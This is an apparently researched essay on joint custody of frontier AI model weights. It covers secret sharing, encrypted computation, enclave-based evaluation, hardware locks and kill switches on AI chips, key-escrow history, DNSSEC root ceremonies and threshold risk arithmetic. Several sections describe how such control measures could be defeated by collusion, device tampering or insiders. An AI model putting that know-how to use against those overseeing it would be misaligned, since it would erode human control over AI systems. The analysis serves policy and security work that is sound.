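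The consent rule requires every party to contribute to every answer, and if one withdraws, the calculation ends without a result. The weights stay secret even if all the parties but one collude. However, Seo and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, and their system does not check where a model came from. The owner also makes the shares from readable weights, and nothing in the system prevents the owner from keeping a readable copy.

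Homomorphic encryption, a related technique, lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. If decrypting the answer requires a key from every party, any party can veto a result. In 2018 Martic and colleagues reported that the technique made each multiplication more than a thousand times slower. Reuel and colleagues later cited a hundredfold slowdown for even the best encrypted methods, and called for a first demonstration that either technique could govern a shared model.

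### Stages that stop fitting together

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, return to splitting the weights and add a defence against people who collect the parts one by one. The researchers want strangers to pool their computers to train a large model and share the income from it, but nobody will pay for access if a participant can take a copy.

The participants divide the model into consecutive stages, and each computer holds only one. An attacker could still collect all the stages over time by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name to receive a different one. To prevent this, neighbouring stages keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, if the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, together they multiply by 30. They still do so if the first stage doubles its number to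 12 and the second halves its number to 2.5. But an attacker who took the first stage before this change and the second stage after it has 6 and 2.5, which multiply to 15. In a real model, each stage has large tables of numbers, and the factors are random tables that the participants delete after use. Shamir's renewed shares work on the same principle, because an old share cannot be combined with a new one.

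The reported drawbacks are small. On language models with half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 changes left performance almost unchanged. With a change every 30 seconds, answers took about 3% longer and the model needed about 10% more memory. Long and colleagues also joined mismatched stages and trained the result until it worked, which took at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch, or a hardness of about 0.6 on the DeepMind team's scale.

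Their formulas also show how much the changes help against a small attacker. For example, a model might have 16 stages, and an attacker might have a 1% chance of holding any given stage during each 30-second period. If the stages never changed, the attacker would have about a 90% chance of collecting all 16 within 500 periods, or a little over four hours. With the changes, the chance is about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

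But the calculation assumes that the attacker controls a tiny fraction of a large network and that most participants are honest. Joint custody of a dangerous model would more likely involve a handful of institutions, each holding a large part of the model. If they colluded, they could assemble matching stages at once. Long and colleagues tested everything in simulation on single machines.

Their most important concession is that if no one can assemble the weights, no one can inspect them or switch the model off, which hinders safety testing and could help people who want to run harmful services. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together. This seems a weak substitute for inspection and shutdown when a model's own developers have had trouble controlling it.

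### Agreeing on a program

A secure enclave (the isolated part of a machine used in confidential computing) lets the parties share control without dividing the model, because they can agree beforehand on the only program the enclave may run.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The trial addressed a problem in testing models for dangerous knowledge. The government may not want to show a company its questions about biological weapons, and the company does not want to hand over its weights.

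The institute supplied the questions and the code for running them on the model. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. Once both sides had approved the code, OpenMined's system placed the model and the questions in the enclave, which produced certificates showing that it had run only the approved code. The evaluation took less than two hours. Either side could have refused any of the calculations, so this was a working example of shared control between a company and a government body.

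The trial was deliberately low-stakes. It used GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and biology questions that were also public. Beers and Toner accept that the largest models would require significant engineering work, but they consider the basic research problems solved. Reuel and colleagues were more cautious. When they wrote, enclaves on AI chips were new, mostly could not span several chips, and had received little independent testing. Testers had already found numerous potential weaknesses in the older enclaves on ordinary processors. The trial is good evidence that the procedure works when both parties want it to, but the caution seems justified for a model that somebody would try very hard to steal.

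The trial also gave the institute a much narrower role than that of a custodian. In the notation used earlier, the rule was

> inside the enclave: Anthropic **and** the institute
>
> outside the enclave: Anthropic alone

Joint custody would require the weights to exist only inside enclaves the company could not open by itself. Anthropic could also have declined to take part. Beers and Toner suggest legislation requiring companies to cooperate with important research they would rather refuse.

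### Locking the weights to the chips

The most demanding proposals would build the rules into the chips that train and run the models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let governments stop very large training runs. Model locking, one part of the plan, is close to joint custody. A secure processor beside each AI chip would encrypt the weights before they could leave the chip. The company could train and test the model, but would need a key from an oversight body to move it to other machines or put it on the market.

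A national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators could hold the key, and the plan allows several parties to hold it jointly. Locking has an advantage over encrypting a finished model, because the company never has a readable file that it could secretly keep. It would also suit anyone who wants future models to stay inside the companies, because it would enforce that policy physically.

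Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that locking would not stop a company from misusing a model on its own premises, so their proposal combines locking with limits on training. They also report an estimate that the technology needs one to five more years of research. Chip makers would also have to change their designs.

A more general design could, in principle, restrict internal use as well. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor everything that goes in and out. They call the design flexHEG. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip. The second processor could

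- encrypt the weights so that only particular other devices could decrypt them,
- refuse to run a model without its safeguards, and
- block training runs above a certain size unless the operator had a current licence.

Whoever controlled the second processor's software would set these rules. That could be the chip's owner, a regulator or a quorum of states. The same devices could also let one country run another's model in private, without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards.

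Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how states might share control of the rules. In their basic version, any change must be signed by every member of a small group of major states or blocs, called the approvers. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version. To prevent a single approver from halting every chip by refusing to sign a replacement, a majority can extend the current rules. With five approvers, changing the rules takes all five signatures and extending them takes three. Any three approvers can therefore let the rules expire by refusing to sign, and in the strictest version the chips would then stop.

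They also consider a *k*-of-*n* vote among more states, but expect powerful states to reject it. If a change needs five votes out of seven, a country with one vote cannot block a rule aimed at its own companies, because blocking takes three. Requiring unanimity protects each approver from the others, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI limit how strict the rules can be.

Aarne and Petrie examine whether rival powers would keep such an agreement, using a simple model of two states that can either cooperate or race. They find that cooperation could last if each side saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in a race, thought breaking the agreement first would give it no more than a 75% chance of winning, and valued victory only moderately more than the existing balance of power. They describe the model as simplistic, and its result depends on governments holding a view of the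 danger that many may not share.

They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". Their safeguards include requiring several states to consent to each rule, exempting personal devices, and always permitting some basic uses, such as small groups of chips and models that the authorities have already judged safe. A milder version would verify what companies had done but could not stop them.

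The most worrying concession for weights is that a thief may need to defeat only one device, whereas someone who wants to train a forbidden model in secret must tamper with a large number of chips. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough laboratory tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. This would have a 63% chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices were doctored, but only a 0.1% chance if one was. Other precautions, such as supervised factories and the random allocation of chips to customers, would help, but the system is still considerably better suited to enforcing limits on training than to protecting weights, which can't be made secret again after a leak.

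FlexHEG also cannot detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching a computer system for weaknesses. The calculation is the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

None of this exists as a finished product. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that building the technology into new chips and waiting for those chips to replace the old ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work. A manufacturer that had started in April 2025 would finish between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding components to existing chips would be quicker, and changing only their software quicker still, but both would give weaker protection.

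Cost also matters. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the tolerable burden is 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leaders. Companies have their own reason to pay for some of this, because the same hardware would protect their weights from theft. They have much less reason to pay for the part that lets somebody else set the rules, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building such controls into its products.

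### Proving that a company still has a model

Some advocates make a more modest proposal to address the risk that a company will lose or delete a model. They want public proof that the company still has the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists, but outsiders have no way to check. The advocates want proof partly so that future AI models could also see that the company had kept its promise.

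The company would first register a fingerprint of the weights file, a short number computed from the whole file that changes if any part of it changes. At regular intervals, it would have to answer a mathematical challenge about randomly chosen pieces of the file. It could answer correctly only if it still had those pieces, and the answer would reveal nothing about their contents. If the company had lost 1% of the file, a challenge covering 460 random pieces would detect the loss about 99% of the time.

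The cryptography already exists, and storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year. Registration is the weak point, because a company could register and preserve a file full of zeros. An independent auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file contained the correct model.

Proof of retention is safer than giving a custodian a spare copy, because it doesn't create another copy that could be stolen. It would suit anyone worried about deletion, including investigators who might want to examine a model years after an incident. But it can only show that the company has at least one copy, whereas joint custody requires that the company has no copies outside the shared arrangement.

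## The case against third-party keys, and how far it applies to weights

Critics of key escrow argued that a spare key makes encrypted data less safe even if everyone who handles the key is honest. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists set out this argument in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They included Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography, Ronald Rivest, who co-invented the RSA encryption system, and Blaze, who had exposed Clipper's weak checksum.

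By 1997 the Clinton administration had moved from Clipper to private key-recovery agents. In its report, the group asked whether any key-recovery system could safely do what governments wanted. It took no position on particular bills or products, and left others to judge how much the police would gain. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) reissued the report under almost the same title a year later, with a preface answering their critics.

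### A second way in

Key recovery adds a second way into the data, one the owner does not control and, in the government's version, cannot see. Hiding it removes a safeguard, because the owner has the strongest reason to watch for keys released by mistake or in response to a forged request.

A recovery agent would also hold keys for many customers at once, so thieves could justify putting far more effort into attacking the agent than any one customer. Dividing each key between agents would help, but Abelson and colleagues estimated that it would at least double the agents' costs. The police would need a fast system for reassembling the parts, and thieves could attack that system or steal the assembled key. The danger would last for years, during which an agent might neglect its security, go bankrupt or sell itself to a customer's competitor.

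Key recovery also conflicts with forward secrecy. With forward secrecy, two telephones agree on a new key for each call and destroy it when the call ends, so nobody can decrypt a recording afterwards, even by stealing the keys to later calls. Key recovery requires somebody to keep the means of decrypting every call in case the police ask for it.

The group's greatest concern was the size of the system. They counted more than 800 encryption products and more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone, and they expected thousands of recovery agents and about 100 million internet users by 2000. For each request, a recovery agent would have to identify the officer, check the court order, find the right key, deliver it securely and keep a record. US rules allowed two hours for this, day or night. Officers would have to prove their identity with their own keys, so a thief who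 stole one officer's key might use it to request many other keys.

Some critics replied that companies were already building key-recovery products. Abelson and colleagues answered that many of these products served narrow purposes, and that nobody had shown such a system could be secure and affordable on the scale governments wanted. They reasonably placed the burden of proof on the advocates of key recovery, but they did not prove that secure escrow is impossible. When they wrote that the task was beyond the "current competency of the field", they were describing 1990s engineering, which could improve.

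All eleven returned to the question with four new colleagues after the FBI and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for access to encrypted phones and messages. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) concluded that mandatory access would do more damage than it would have done in the 1990s. Engineers would have to build it into millions of apps, and each new feature can interact with others to create flaws. Companies would also have to give up forward secrecy, which they were rapidly adopting.

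"Keys Under Doormats" also revisits a 1992 warning from an FBI unit that within three years no more than 40% of court-ordered wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. This did not happen, and the police ended up with better means of surveillance than before. That weakens the case for escrow, which relied heavily on expected harm. It should also be some warning to advocates of shared control over weights, who argue partly from harms that have not yet happened.

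### What governments asked for

The group traced most of the difficulty to four requirements that governments had set:

- **Access without notice.** The police could get a key without the owner's knowledge or consent.
- **Universal adoption.** Nearly all encryption would include key recovery, whether or not its users wanted it.
- **Speed.** Agents would supply a key within two hours, at any time of day.
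- **Live traffic.** The system would cover calls and messages in transit as well as stored files.

Businesses, which wanted spare keys mainly for stored data, needed very little of this. They could keep a spare in a bank's safe deposit box. Whoever asked for it would usually be a colleague the manager knew, and neither would need to hide the request.

In 1998 Abelson and colleagues wrote that it is "not difficult to design and implement small-scale systems" that recover keys, and noted that many organisations already had ways of doing so. This is encouraging for weight custody, but custodians of dangerous weights would care mostly about ensuring that nobody else gets the keys. That is harder, and the government's standards for export approval did not test for it.

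A remark in the 2015 paper applies more directly to weights. Abelson and colleagues wrote that security engineers would normally keep extremely valuable credentials offline or split them among several holders, but that the police's demand for speed made both impractical. The best-known critics of escrow therefore regard splitting a key as normal practice when the secret is very valuable and the holders have time to act carefully. Both conditions fit the key to a stored file of frontier weights well.

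### The requirements applied to weights

| Requirement | Why it made escrow hard | Does weight custody need it? | Effect on the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access without notice | Owners could not catch false requests | No, because the owner knows the arrangement | Weakens, but less so if outsiders can open the file without the owner |
| Universal adoption | The system had thousands of agents and millions of users | No for files of weights; largely yes for rules built into AI chips | Weakens for files, holds for chips |
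| Keys within two hours | Agents had no time for careful checks or offline storage | No for copying or releasing weights; yes for keeping a service running | Weakens for release, grows for running models |
| Live traffic as well as stored data | Agents had to keep keys that users would otherwise destroy | No for a stored file; yes for a model in service | Weakens for storage, grows for running models |

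Whether the owner knows about the access matters most. A rule that always requires the owner's consent adds no second way in, and even a rule that lets outsiders act alone can require them to tell the owner whenever they do. The owner could then object to a false request, which Clipper's users had no chance to do. A secret investigation of the developer would be an exception, because it would again involve access without the owner's knowledge.

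Even when custody gives nobody new permission, it still adds storage for the custodians' shares, software to record approvals, and links between institutions. A flaw in any of these could help a thief, so a badly built custody system could leave the weights less safe than before. The 2015 warning about complexity therefore applies to every version of joint custody, though a system with five custodians is much easier to examine than one that includes millions of apps.

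Some invented numbers show how much scale matters. Suppose each of the 17,000 American agencies requests one key a month, and recovery agents wrongly grant one request in 10,000. The agents would handle 204,000 requests a year and give about 20 keys to the wrong people. Now suppose custodians consider one request a month for each of ten dangerous models. They would handle 120 requests a year and, at the same error rate, make one wrong release about every 83 years.

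On these numbers, wrong releases are 1,700 times rarer under weight custody. Custody would still do more harm if one leaked model were more than 1,700 times as damaging as one wrongly released key, which is quite possible for a model that could help people make biological weapons. The calculation leaves out thieves who break in without making a request. Custodians have an easier job than escrow agents because there are few models to protect, but they have to do it much better.

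The objection that escrow creates a rich target for thieves also applies differently to weights. Escrow would have gathered keys that were scattered among millions of users. A developer already keeps its weights in a few places, and any capable thief knows who the developers are, so dividing the key spreads out something that was already concentrated. But the problem would return if every developer used the same few custodians. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues illustrated this risk with the US Office of Personnel Management, whose poor security had just caused many federal agencies to lose sensitive data.

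Cost is less of an obstacle for weights. Doubling the cost of key storage matters to a company selling a cheap product to millions of users, but hardly at all to one that has spent tens of millions of dollars training a single model.

Universal adoption is still a problem for proposals that put the rules into hardware, such as flexHEG, because they would need to cover almost every chip that could run a stolen model or train a forbidden one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes monitoring only large systems of advanced AI chips, which are a tiny fraction of all chips, and exempting gaming hardware. This would greatly reduce the number of people affected. But the proposal's supporters acknowledge that monitoring would have to expand if people learned to train dangerous models on cheaper chips.

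### When the model is running

Custodians would again have to respond quickly once they let a company run its model. Suppose a service uses 1,000 machines, and each restarts once a month. On average, a machine would need the key about every 43 minutes, including at night. If three of five custodians had to approve each restart, together they would give about 100 approvals a day.

The custodians would probably automate their approvals. But a computer that approves requests at any hour amounts to the highly sensitive key that Abelson and colleagues warned about, one that must always be available. The custodians could instead approve the service once and let secure hardware give the key to each machine, but they could then do little more than refuse the next approval.

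Weights also cannot have forward secrecy in the way that a telephone call can. Telephones can destroy the key to a call once it ends, but the company must keep a key to the weights for as long as it uses them. Re-encrypting the stored file with a new key every week would stop a thief with an old key from opening the new file, but not from opening an old copy they already have.

Replacing a key helps much less with model weights than in ordinary cryptography. Someone who loses a signature key can revoke it and get another, and someone whose encryption key leaks can protect future messages with a new one, although a thief can still read any old messages they recorded. A leaked model is like those old messages, because a new key does nothing about the stolen copy. A Clipper unit key exposed the calls of one telephone, whereas one readable copy of the weights gives a thief everything the custodians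 were guarding.

### Substitutes

Even a perfectly secure escrow system would have had trouble with people who used other encryption. In 1991, two years before the government announced Clipper, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files. PGP kept no spare key for the government, and it soon spread around the world. Anyone who distrusted escrow could use it, as long as their correspondents did too.

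Abelson and colleagues made the same point about later proposals. Suspects could use encryption software without escrow, or buy it from a country that did not require escrow. To prevent this, a government would have to consider blocking foreign apps or making it a crime to use them. Denning had earlier proposed licensing encryption products to make software without escrow harder to find.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the closest equivalent for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing weights is as irreversible as leaking them. Custodians of a closed model have no control over open ones, so how much the custodians can achieve depends partly on how far behind the open models are.

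Recent estimates put the gap at between four and seven months:

| Who measured it | When | What they measured | How far behind open models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the most recent figure. The figure is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had the highest cyber score of any open model. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed. Epoch AI compared its estimated gap in general ability to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

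The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. All these figures also cover only models that companies have made available. The unreleased models that worried Mills's sources are further ahead, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

The comparison with PGP is therefore limited, because choosing PGP over Clipper did not mean accepting weaker encryption, while choosing an open model today means getting roughly what the best closed models could do several months ago. Custody can keep the newest abilities away from most people for that long, but older abilities can be dangerous too. In a report Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

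AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If open models are four to seven months behind, custodians who take three months to decide whether defenders may use a model use up 43% to 75% of that time. A custody agreement would therefore need a faster procedure for defenders than for a general release, with its own protection against false requests.

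Substitutes matter less when the aim is to stop a company from misusing its own model. The company's advantage would come from having a better model than its rivals or the public could get. An open model six months behind does not remove that advantage, and custodians could still usefully restrain the company during those months.

### Nvidia's use of the Clipper story

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* used the history of key escrow to argue against hardware controls. Tom's Hardware attributes it to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. To prevent smuggling to China, members of Congress had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips. Reber wrote mainly about a stronger measure, a "kill switch" for disabling a chip remotely.

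Reber called Clipper an example of "everything wrong with built-in backdoors". He argued that it had serious flaws, created central points for adversaries to attack and damaged users' confidence. He compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. He accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as a feature that wipes a lost phone.

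Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* notes that the US government had recently lifted a ban on selling the company's H20 chips to China. Nvidia was facing accusations there that its chips contained kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up. The fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. This doesn't make Reber's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the comparison with Clipper fits each proposal.

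The fund argues that a location check is unlike Clipper, which had a secret cipher and existed to let the government read private calls. In a location check, a computer would send a signal to the chip and time the reply, which would give the chip's position to within about 50 miles. The owner would know about the software and control it, and the software could not read or stop the chip's work. The bill also rules out requiring a kill switch.

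Supporters of broader controls have drawn similar lessons. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends that chips share information only with the owner's knowledge and consent, and that chip makers publish how the controls work. Like Aarne and Petrie, it suggests requiring several countries to agree to any change in the rules.

Openness addresses only part of the objection. The government announced Clipper publicly, but people would not have known when it was listening to their calls. Publishing a design lets outsiders look for flaws, and notifying the owner makes abuse harder to hide. But a published design can still have flaws, and supporters of open designs admit that publishing too much could help people get around them.

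Enforcing custody in hardware also takes more than a location check. The chip would have to block a model from running without the custodians' permission, which is very close to the kill switch that the fund says it opposes. Defenders would have to argue that such a switch is acceptable when the owner knows about it and no single party can use it. Dividing control addresses the complaint about the car dealer, because no one could apply the brake alone, but not the complaint about a central weakness, since the same flaw could exist in every chip.

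Nvidia has since moved towards declared location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the bill's tracking measures. Nvidia's industry association had called the measures "potentially infeasible". On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tool for verifying where its chips are, so that the Commerce Department could audit them. The tool reports a chip's identity and location, but custodians of weights would need hardware that could refuse to run a model.

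## Whether custodians can be trusted, and what insiders can do

Hardware that requires permission to run a model is only as trustworthy as the people who give permission. Several custodians are safer than one if they are unlikely to fail together. Clipper's designers divided each unit key between two agencies for this reason, but critics doubted the agencies were separate enough.

### Two agencies under one president

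The two custodians were NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and an office of the Treasury. Both departments belong to the executive branch, and the president chooses their heads. The Department of Justice, which was supposed to audit the system, and the FBI, which would request keys, belong to the same branch. NIST had also published the standard and helped run the escrow program, so it had a stake in the program's success.

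Critics objected that two agencies under one authority are not independent. Dividing the key between them protected against a dishonest clerk or a burglar at one agency, but much less against an administration that decided to break its own rules, because it could command both. A court or a private body would have been harder to command. The objection did not depend on either agency having done anything wrong.

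Under the 1995 proposal for private escrow agents, the agents would no longer have shared a superior, although the government would still have approved them. As companies, they would also have had a reason to cut costs. Abelson and colleagues observed that an agent with poorly paid staff, weak physical security and no liability insurance would probably cost less to run than a good one.

They also noticed that, oddly, the rules required a company that kept its own spare keys to separate the employees who held the keys from the people whose data the keys opened, so that nobody would learn when the police had obtained one. The key-holders would have had to keep secrets from their colleagues on behalf of the police. Appointing a developer's own staff as custodians creates a similar conflict, because they would have to refuse requests from their employer.

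### Ideology, greed and blackmail

In their 1998 report, Abelson and colleagues warned that anyone who designs, builds or runs a key-recovery system might abuse the position out of ideology, greed or fear of blackmail. They noted that many people in sensitive posts had recently betrayed the trust placed in them, and saw no reason to expect better from escrow agents. They thought the danger was greater in an international system, where a whole institution might take part in the abuse. A country's police, for example, might use their access to help that country's companies.

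Requiring several custodians to agree helps more against some of these motives than others. A briber who needs three of five custodians has to find three who will take the money, and anyone approached might report it. If each had an even chance of doing so, three approaches would go unreported only one time in eight. A blackmailer has the same difficulty and also needs damaging information about three people.

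Ideology is harder to guard against, because people can share a conviction without anyone recruiting them. Custodians from one professional community might all believe that the public has a right to a model, or that a rival country will win unless their own government gets a copy. Three who agreed could then break the rules together and think they were doing right. This is a reason to choose custodians who disagree about AI, even though they will take longer to decide.

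Multi-party authorization does not restrain an institution that itself decides to abuse its position, so an institution should count as one custodian no matter how many of its employees hold parts of its share.

How much damage an insider can do also depends on how much one key opens. Abelson and colleagues warned that a recovery agent with a single key for all its customers would have a "global, single point of failure". Giving each customer a separate key reduced the danger, but the keys were hard to manage for a large population. Custodians of weights would have only a few models, so they could easily use a different key for each. A thief who copied the shares for one model would then get only that model, though three custodians who conspired to release one model could still release the others.

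### The key to the internet's name system

The root key of the domain name system (DNS) is a public example of shared custody that has been running since 2010. DNS translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Someone who could forge its answers could send people to a false website, so its operators added digital signatures, in a scheme called DNSSEC. The root key signs a second key, which signs the list of top-level domains such as .com and .org. Computers that check these signatures start from the root key, so whoever controlled it could make forged answers look genuine.

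ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, one on each coast of the United States. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. About once a quarter, people meet at one of the sites to use the key, in what ICANN calls a ceremony. A participant describes the procedure in *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

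ICANN's staff carry out the signing. To get at the equipment they need outsiders, known as Trusted Community Representatives, who hold the physical keys to boxes inside the safes. Other people can open the safes but not the boxes. Each site has seven of these representatives, called Crypto Officers, and BTW Media reports that the normal procedure requires three of the seven. Another seven people hold shares for recovering the key after a disaster, and recovery requires five of them. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out the people who open the safes, the ordinary rule is

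> ICANN's staff **and** any 3 of 7 Crypto Officers

This is joint custody, because the staff cannot use the key alone and neither can the officers.

According to *Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, invites members of the technical community to volunteer for these positions and considers them when a place opens. It excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, with PTI (the ICANN affiliate that does the work) or with Verisign, the company that prepares the keys for signing. The 21 current officers and share holders come from 17 countries, and only three are from the United States.

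The selection rules let the organisation under scrutiny run the process for choosing its own witnesses, which is a weakness. Four of the 21 witnesses have also served since 2010, three of them as holders of recovery shares. Long service builds experience, but it also gives an attacker years to work on the same people, whose names IANA publishes. The risk seems acceptable because the witnesses never touch the root key itself and would need ICANN's staff and equipment to misuse it.

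ICANN streams the ceremonies live, and according to CircleID (2023), external auditors attend alongside staff and community representatives. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs (*DNSSEC Information*). Participants check serial numbers and the seals on tamper-evident bags, and finish by reviewing what went wrong. After one review, the organisers added a plastic shield to hide the contacts on a memory card.

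Small departures from the script are common. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, noted that the 57th ceremony was the first without any in his two years in the role. APNIC's contributor recalls a more serious problem, when a failed lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by two days.

The delay was manageable because ICANN signs well in advance. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* records a ceremony on 12 February 2025, with the next day held in reserve, that produced signatures for the quarter starting 48 days later, on 1 April. Custodians of weights could copy this for release decisions, which rarely have to happen on a particular day. They would have less room for delay if a running service depended on their approval.

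The root key's custodians have an easier job than custodians of weights would. They do much the same thing each time, and a witness can check every step without judging whether the signing is wise. Custodians of weights would have to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, using evidence that the company might want to keep secret, and they could follow the procedure perfectly and still decide badly. People would also lobby them and might offer them jobs.

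ICANN can also replace its key. LACNIC's contributor, writing during a planned replacement, cites a Verisign study in which about 90% of the computers that check signatures had accepted the new key after a month's wait. Nobody can replace leaked weights that way. The root key is therefore good evidence that strangers from many countries can run a threshold scheme for years, but weaker evidence that they could safely make judgements about dangerous models.

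### How much a threshold helps

Suppose that each custodian has a 5% chance of being compromised during the life of an agreement, whether by bribery, theft or their own choice, and that these failures are independent. The 5% is invented but useful for comparing the rules.

With a single custodian, the weights are exposed in 5% of cases. In a 3-of-5 scheme, an attacker needs at least three. The chance that three particular custodians fail and the other two do not is

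> 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0113%

There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, which brings the chance that exactly three fail to 0.113%. Adding the small chance that four or five fail gives 0.12%, or about one case in 860.

Shares can also be lost through fire, death, carelessness or deliberate destruction by an insider. If each share independently has a 5% chance of being lost, the same method gives the chance that too few remain.

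| Rule | Enough custodians compromised to open the file | Too many shares lost to open it |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

Requiring all five custodians makes the chance of compromise negligible, at about one in 3.2 million, but it locks everyone out more than a fifth of the time. Such a lockout forced an association of cryptographers to repeat its 2025 election after one of three trustees lost a key. The table also shows why ICANN might want different thresholds for its two groups. The 3-of-7 rule makes it very likely that enough officers can attend an ordinary ceremony, and the 5-of-7 rule better protects the recovery shares, which the holders hope never to use.

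All these figures assume that custodians fail independently. Now add a 1% chance of some event that compromises all of them at once, such as a flaw in equipment they all use. For the 3-of-5 scheme, the chance of compromise becomes

> 1% + (99% × 0.12%) ≈ 1.1%

which is almost ten times as high. Adding custodians hardly helps. A 5-of-9 scheme has only a 0.003% chance of compromise through separate failures, but the common cause keeps the total at 1.0%. Halving the chance of the common cause, and staying with five custodians, would bring the total down to about 0.6%. Clipper's 2-of-2 rule would go from 0.25% to 1.2% with the same 1% chance of an improper order to both agencies. Independence therefore matters more than number, at least once there are a few custodians.

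A common cause that reaches only some of the custodians can also do a lot of damage. Suppose that two of the five work for the same organisation, and anyone who compromises the organisation gets both shares:

| Who holds the shares in a 3-of-5 scheme | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|
| Five separate organisations | 0.12% |
| One organisation holds two shares | 0.73% |
| One organisation holds three shares | 5% |

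With two shares in one place, the scheme is only as safe as a 2-of-3 scheme, and with three it is no safer than a single custodian. A takeover could therefore undo much of a custody agreement's protection without anyone touching a share. The agreement would need rules for when one custodian buys another, or when staff move from one custodian to another.

The risk also grows over time. If 5% is the risk in each *year*, and a thief can keep every share collected over ten years, each custodian has a 40% chance of having lost a share by the end. The 3-of-5 scheme then has a 32% chance of failing. If the custodians renew their shares every year, and each year starts afresh, the chance of failure over the ten years is about 1.2%. But renewal only protects against stolen copies. A corrupt custodian who stays in the job receives the new share, so the custodians themselves also need checking and replacing.

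### Insiders at AI companies

The arithmetic covers only the chance that custodians fail, but weights can leak in other ways. If the developer's own staff have a 5% chance of leaking the weights from the machines that run them, putting the stored file in a 3-of-5 scheme leaves the total risk at 5.1%. Custodians may still be worth having because they can stop the developer from releasing a model, but they can't make up for poor security inside the company.

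AI companies do not claim to have solved this problem. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, quote a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards, because defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give the example of insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service, and add that even the best vetting cannot remove the risk because foreign agents are difficult to catch.

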